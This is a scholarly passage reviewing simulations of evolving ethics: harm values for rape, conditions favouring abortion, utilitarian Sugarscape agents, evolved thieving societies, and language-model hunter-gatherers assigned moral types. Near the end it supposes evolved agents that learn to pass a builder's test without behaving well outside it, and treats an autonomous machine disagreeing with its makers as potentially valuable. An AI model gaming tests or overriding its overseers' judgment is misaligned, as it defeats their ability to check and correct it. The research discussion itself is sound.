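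The number of attempts also matters for judging prevention. By the combined figures, an attempt does slightly more harm with prevention at 0.9 than at 0.5, because the attacker is more likely to lose 60 units of health as a punishment. Stronger prevention then raises total welfare only if it reduces the number of attempts by about a tenth or more. By utility alone, stronger prevention makes each attempt less harmful, so it is worthwhile even if it deters no one. A simulation could measure the deterrent effect, which can't be worked out from the table.

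The difference between the two sets of figures illustrates Lasquety-Reyes's other objection, that the program conflates utility and health. Anyone adding up the harm must decide whether to include the attacker's 60 units. Because a victim's trauma also lowers the victim's health, entering −150 instead of −70 would have changed both the course of evolution and the moral assessment.

*Evolving Ethics* acknowledges that the values could perhaps evolve instead of being fixed, as utilities later did in the simulation by Korb and Brumley. The programmer would then not have to choose a number, but this would create a worse problem. Evolved utilities follow reproductive success, at least roughly, so the harm of rape would depend on how much it reduced the victim's number of descendants. The rape of a woman past childbearing age would then count as almost harmless. It would be better to keep the values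 fixed within each run, vary them widely between runs, and report where the verdict changes.

### Abortion

The result for abortion varied with the environment. According to Stocker, an unexpected fall in the food supply made abortion beneficial to the population, particularly when children needed a lot of investment after birth. Lasquety-Reyes reports that abortion was ethical in the simulation only in some extreme cases, such as a drought.

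The explanation begins with the individual mother. What she has already spent on the pregnancy is gone whether or not she continues, so only the remaining cost matters. Let s be the chance that the child survives to adulthood if she continues, and let d be the number of later surviving children she loses by raising it. Ending the pregnancy leaves her with more surviving children on average if

s < d.

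Suppose that a child needs 200 units of food after birth. In normal conditions it has an 80% chance of surviving, and raising it reduces the mother's expected number of later children by 0.5, so she does better to continue the pregnancy (0.8 > 0.5). If the food supply collapses, the child's chance falls to 10%, and trying to raise it reduces her expected number of later children by 0.4, because she could starve too. She then does better to end the pregnancy (0.1 < 0.4). If the child needed only 20 units, the reduction might be 0.04, and she would do better to continue even in the shortage. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why abortion is more advantageous when a child needs high investment after birth.

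Abortion has an advantage over abstaining only when conditions worsen between conception and birth, so the fall in food has to be sudden. An agent that could foresee a shortage would do better not to conceive, which would also spare it the burden of pregnancy. If food were always scarce, agents could evolve to mate less often instead.

Other agents can gain too. If the child would probably have died anyway, the 200 units it would have eaten could keep an adult that needs 10 units a round alive for another 20 rounds. This resembles the argument for altruistic suicide in a drought, except that the agent making the choice can also benefit. Abortion can therefore spread without kin selection. It is less certain whether abortion is evolutionarily stable, and in 2002 Mascaro and colleagues described their results on that question as preliminary.

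A benefit to the population may also mean more than one thing. Stocker calls it a "fitness benefit", which concerns survival and reproduction, whereas Lasquety-Reyes reports a conclusion about utility. These could differ if, for example, abortion helped a population recover its numbers after a drought but left its members in worse health.

The verdict on abortion depends less obviously on a value set by hand than the verdict on rape does. It changes with the food supply and the resources needed to raise a child, so nobody could infer it from a short list of harms. The programmers still had to choose how many resources a child requires before and after birth and how severe the food shortage would be. Their results would be most useful for showing the conditions under which abortion helps, which others could check by changing those settings.

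Such a map would still leave out most of what people disagree about. Many opponents of abortion believe that a fetus has a moral status that makes killing it wrong, but in the comparison of total utility, an aborted fetus counts the same as a child who was never conceived, as an agent missing from the population. Many defenders of abortion argue from a woman's right to decide what happens to her body, but the agents have no rights, and no wishes about whether to become parents beyond the rules they inherit.

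The same reasoning would apply just after birth. If most of the investment is still to come, a mother in a famine would save nearly as much by abandoning a newborn as by ending the pregnancy. Most people see a large moral difference between the two. A programmer could add that difference by giving the death of a newborn a large negative utility, but would have to decide how large before running the simulation.

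## From simulated ethics to ethical machines

In *Ethics of AI*, published three years before *Evolving Ethics*, Korb (2007) asked what kind of AI people might build (moral, immoral or amoral) and whether building it would be ethical. He argued that the two questions are more closely related than they seem.

Korb's argument starts from the gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do, which implies that technology is neutral and any blame belongs to the user. He allows that this might hold for much technology, but not for a genuinely autonomous AI. Unlike a gun, such a machine would arguably be an artificial moral agent, capable of acting ethically or unethically in its own right. Whether its builders ought to build it therefore depends partly on how it is likely to behave.

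A machine can be autonomous, in the sense of acting without instructions, and still not be a moral agent. A wolf hunts without instructions, but nobody thinks it does wrong by killing a sheep. A machine that was autonomous only in this sense could do great harm, perhaps without anyone being responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023) includes it in a survey of reasons against building advanced AI. The survey also covers an objection by Ryan Tonkens that bears on Korb's second question. Tonkens argues that building a machine that follows Kant's ethics would be wrong by Kant's standards, because its designers would inevitably treat it as a means and not as an end.

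None of the chapters of *Evolving Ethics* that Stocker describes is about building machines. This section therefore infers what the book's method implies for machines, and these inferences should not be attributed to Mascaro, Korb, Nicholson and Woodberry. Researchers could use simulation to compare moralities and learn which of them work in a society, to test machines that follow an ethics someone has chosen for them, or to let machines evolve an ethics of their own.

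### Comparing moralities

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Peter Danielson programmed players with different moral principles for games such as the prisoner's dilemma and asked which principles served the players best. The Monash group asked instead what was best for the population.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, made such a comparison with language models. Each run starts with eight hunter-gatherers, and the model GPT-5-mini decides what each of them does. They lose health over time and die when it runs out. They can collect plants safely or hunt animals, which yield more food but fight back, so hunting works better in groups. They can also send messages, give health to others, rob, fight and have children. A written instruction gives each agent one of four moral types:

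- Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, even agents that exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who treat others the same way.
- Kin-focused agents help only their family.
- Selfish agents help no one, including their own children, though they do want to have children.

Every run began with two agents of each type. The researchers counted a type as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80.

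| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. The totals fit this conclusion, but the first row does not, because selfish agents survived there as often as reciprocal ones. In the two middle rows, reciprocal and universal agents differ by only one run.

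The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative than the counts. When food was scarce, selfish agents identified one another as rivals and attacked first. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and lost a useful partner. Universal agents avoided this mistake because they helped everyone. A simulation with fixed strategies could produce the same counts, but it would contain no reasoning.

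In an earlier version of the study, *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, and found that selfish agents took over when communication was costly. They explained that the moral agents spent too long negotiating and too little time finding food. In the 2026 version, selfish agents survived in only one of the four runs with costly communication. The team had changed both the model and the number of runs, so the cause of the difference is unclear. They also tried two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, but only with plentiful food and visible types, where kin-focused agents did best with every model. They did not try these models with costly communication, where the check is most needed because the two versions disagree.

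The study also leaves out half of the Monash method, since it measures which types survive but not how well off the population is. A researcher could measure the population's well-being by running the same world with and without a type, such as the selfish agents, and comparing total health.

### Testing machines that follow a chosen ethics

Kremer-Herman's team built its "digital terrarium" partly to provide ready-made ethical rules for industry. The terrarium is a version of Sugarscape, a simulated world that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. Its agents move around a grid collecting the sugar and spice they need to live. They can also trade, lend, breed, catch diseases and kill members of other tribes for their resources.

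In the original Sugarscape, agents make whichever move gains them the most. The team replaced this with a rule derived from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. Before moving, an agent estimates how much sugar and spice each possible move would gain or lose for everyone it affects nearby. It gives less weight to gains that are uncertain or distant, and picks the move with the highest total. The team then added a selfishness factor, s, so that

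score of a move = s × own gain + (1 − s) × total gain to others.

A utilitarian has an s of 0.5 and so counts everyone equally. An egoist has an s of 1, and an altruist has an s of 0.

Each run started with 250 agents and lasted 5,000 steps, and no agent could live longer than about 100 steps. The team ran every rule from the same 500 starting positions, so that only the rule could account for a difference. Utilitarian societies almost always survived, and soon had more than three times the population of the others. More than half of the egoist and altruist societies died out. Egoists killed one another for their resources. Altruists let themselves starve, or moved within reach of an attacker, whenever this was even slightly better for others. Suicide had helped the Monash group's populations during droughts, but these altruists sacrificed themselves at other times too.

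Kremer-Herman's team presents this as a success for utilitarianism, but its results support a weaker conclusion. Societies with any selfishness factor from 0.05 to 0.85 did about as well as utilitarian ones. At 0.05, an agent weighs its own gain one nineteenth as much as anyone else's, and at 0.85, nearly six times as much. It mattered that agents gave some weight to both themselves and others, but giving equal weight, which distinguishes utilitarianism from ordinary decency, made little difference.

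The measures of success also suit the winners, the utilitarians. Happiness in the simulation consists of sugar and spice, and the team judges a society mainly by its population, wealth and length of life. A rule that gathers resources for the group should do well on such a test. A virtue or duty that did nothing for the food supply would add nothing to the society's score. The team replies that these measures favour greedy agents. That is true of average wealth, where the utilitarians did worse, but not of population or survival, on which the main conclusion rests.

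In 2025, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski asked in *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict* whether a better environment could make ethical agents unnecessary. They gave some greedy agents a basic income of one unit of sugar and one of spice per step, and compared them with greedy agents without the income and with utilitarian agents, which they call cooperative. They then made conflict more likely by adding a fourth tribe, which gives each agent more potential victims, or by raising the maximum loot from a killing. The table gives the number of societies, out of 200, that died out.

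| Tribes | Maximum loot | Greedy | Greedy with basic income | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

When killing brought little gain, the income protected greedy societies almost as well as cooperation did, but one extra unit of loot removed most of that protection. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski infer that AI agents in conflict need to reason ethically themselves, and they apply this to self-driving cars, shopping assistants and military systems from different manufacturers.

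That inference has a gap, because every agent in the cooperative societies was cooperative. A manufacturer controls only its own machines, and needs to know how a cooperative machine fares among greedy ones. The 2024 study came closer to testing this by mixing utilitarians with egoists. When at least 40% of the starting agents were utilitarian, more than half of the societies ended with more agents than they began with, and at 60% about three quarters did. But these figures describe whole societies, and a society could grow while its egoists lived off its utilitarians. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski leave for future work how many greedy agents a cooperative system can withstand.

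### Evolving machines with an ethics of their own

In the terrarium and the hunter-gatherer world, people wrote the moralities and used simulations to compare them. Spronck and Berendsen instead let agents evolve their own rules. Their aim was to explain human morality, not to build machines, but their results indicate what might come of trying to evolve an ethical machine.

Their agents could wander, forage, steal 25 units of health from a neighbour or share a quarter of their own. The researchers classed stealing as destructive egoism and sharing as true altruism, and tried four agent designs. The first was the basic agent. The second added family ties, with children too weak to survive alone. In the third, agents remembered who had shared with them or stolen from them, and in the fourth, every agent had a public reputation. The table shows adult agents' actions late in the run as percentages,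 averaged over 20 surviving societies.

| Design | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Family ties, with a built-in parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Family ties, no instinct, stealing disabled | 82.1 | – | 15.5 |
| Memory | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| Reputation that changes with each act | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Good reputation for life after sharing once | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
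| Bad reputation for life after stealing once | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

Basic agents stole almost as often as they foraged, and their societies were stable. Substantial sharing evolved in only one design, and only after the researchers intervened. At first, all the societies with weak children died out. They survived when parents had an instinct to feed their child if no other rule applied, but then there was no need for sharing to evolve. To get agents to share by their own rules, the researchers removed the instinct, filled all 900 cells with agents at the start and took away the ability to steal. Even then, only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and parents in those societies shared with their own children, which falls far short of treating strangers well.

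When a single gift gave an agent a good reputation for life, sharing rose to 3.7% of actions, though this varied greatly between runs. Stealing fell by more than half when a single theft gave an agent a bad reputation for life, partly because thieves stole from other known thieves, who then often died before they could reproduce.

de Vries and Spronck (2017), in *Evolutionary Cooperation in a Multi-Agent Society*, suspected that the agents lacked a good way to cooperate. In their version, agents need both food and water but can gather only one at a time. An agent can pay a fee to join a group whose members forage and divide the total equally. They report that cooperation helped a society to emerge, particularly when agents differed in what they were good at gathering. Without this option, stealing again made up 46% of actions.

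Gudmunsen nevertheless considers evolution the most promising way to produce an artificial moral agent. In his account, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for its actions, and responsibility requires autonomy. Existing kinds of machine have difficulty meeting both conditions at once. He imagines a Moral Decision Machine that applies a database of human moral decisions to new cases. It responds to moral reasons just as people do, but its judgements are not its own because it always defers to people.

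Design creates a similar difficulty because, according to Gudmunsen, an agent lacks autonomy if another agent is the causal source of its actions, and a machine's designer is often that source. Evolution is not an agent, so a machine that evolved in a simulated world could be autonomous in the way that people are. Gudmunsen does not think evolution is strictly necessary, since he allows that a designed machine could be a moral agent.

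Gudmunsen expects the moral abilities of such machines to develop in the same order as they did in animals. Simple dispositions to help relatives come first and are easy to simulate. Emotions and an understanding of other minds, at about the level of a chimpanzee, are harder. The last step is to represent moral reasons in concepts, which only humans have done, using language. He suggests that builders might have to supply this ability by other means, and admits that doing so could undermine the machine's autonomy.

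The main objection is that selection favours whatever survives in the simulated world, which may not be what the builders value. Spronck and Berendsen's simulation, for example, produced stable societies of thieves. Evolved preferences are hardly more reassuring, since Korb and Brumley found only a weak relation between what their agents came to like and what helped them reproduce. Neither is the same as what is good for others.

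Builders could respond by choosing a world in which the behaviour they want is also the behaviour that survives. They could make theft impossible, make gossip perfectly reliable, or discard every population that fails a utilitarian test. But they would then have to set the value of each outcome by hand, as the Monash group did for the harm of rape, and agents would evolve to pass the test whether or not they behaved well outside it. Close control also defeats Gudmunsen's purpose, because the more the builders control what evolves, the more they become the source of the machine's actions, and the weaker the case that it is autonomous.

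This conflict arises because building a moral agent and building a well-behaved machine are different goals. By Korb's definition, a moral agent can behave unethically. Gudmunsen wants such agents because they could offer a non-human view of ethics and expose errors that people share. An evolved agent that disagrees with its makers could be valuable for that purpose. Someone who wants a machine to look after patients would do better with the Moral Decision Machine.

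### From simple agents to language models

Most of these results come from agents with a few rules, whereas many of today's AI agents run on language models. Simulations of the two kinds of agent seem to give different results. Agents that help strangers never became common in Spronck and Berendsen's world, but universal agents survived in every run of the hunter-gatherer world in which agents' types were hidden.

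The language models' greater intelligence could explain the result, but so could any of three differences between the simulated worlds. Group hunting rewards cooperation, and Spronck and Berendsen's agents had no comparable activity. The children of universal agents are always universal, so no mutant that accepts help and gives none can appear among them. Finally, 80 steps allow far less time for selection than 20,000 rounds.

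Language-model agents also differ in that their morality comes from their training on human writing and from their instructions, and selection changes only how many agents of each type there are. Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, guess each agent's type from its behaviour, and it was right 89% of the time. When they removed the software that handled the agents' memory, planning and reflection, this fell to 67%. How faithfully an agent acts on its instructions therefore depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. A model trained on many stories in which selfish people turn on each other may also be reproducing that pattern when its selfish agents do the same.

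Findings about incentives have the best chance of carrying over to real machines. If robbery yields more, agents that want resources have more reason to rob, whether they consist of seven rules or a large neural network. Findings about survival are harder to transfer. An automated shopping assistant does not starve or reproduce, and its manufacturer may keep it running however badly it treats other assistants, so the extinction of a Sugarscape society has no obvious counterpart among such machines.

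Researchers could test this directly by putting rule-based agents and language-model agents into the same world, with the same payoffs and rules of inheritance, and repeating the test with several language models. If the same moral types survived in each case, simple simulations, which need little computing power, would be a guide to how the more complex agents behave. If the outcome changed with the language model, as it may have between the two versions of the hunter-gatherer study, each new model would need its own test.
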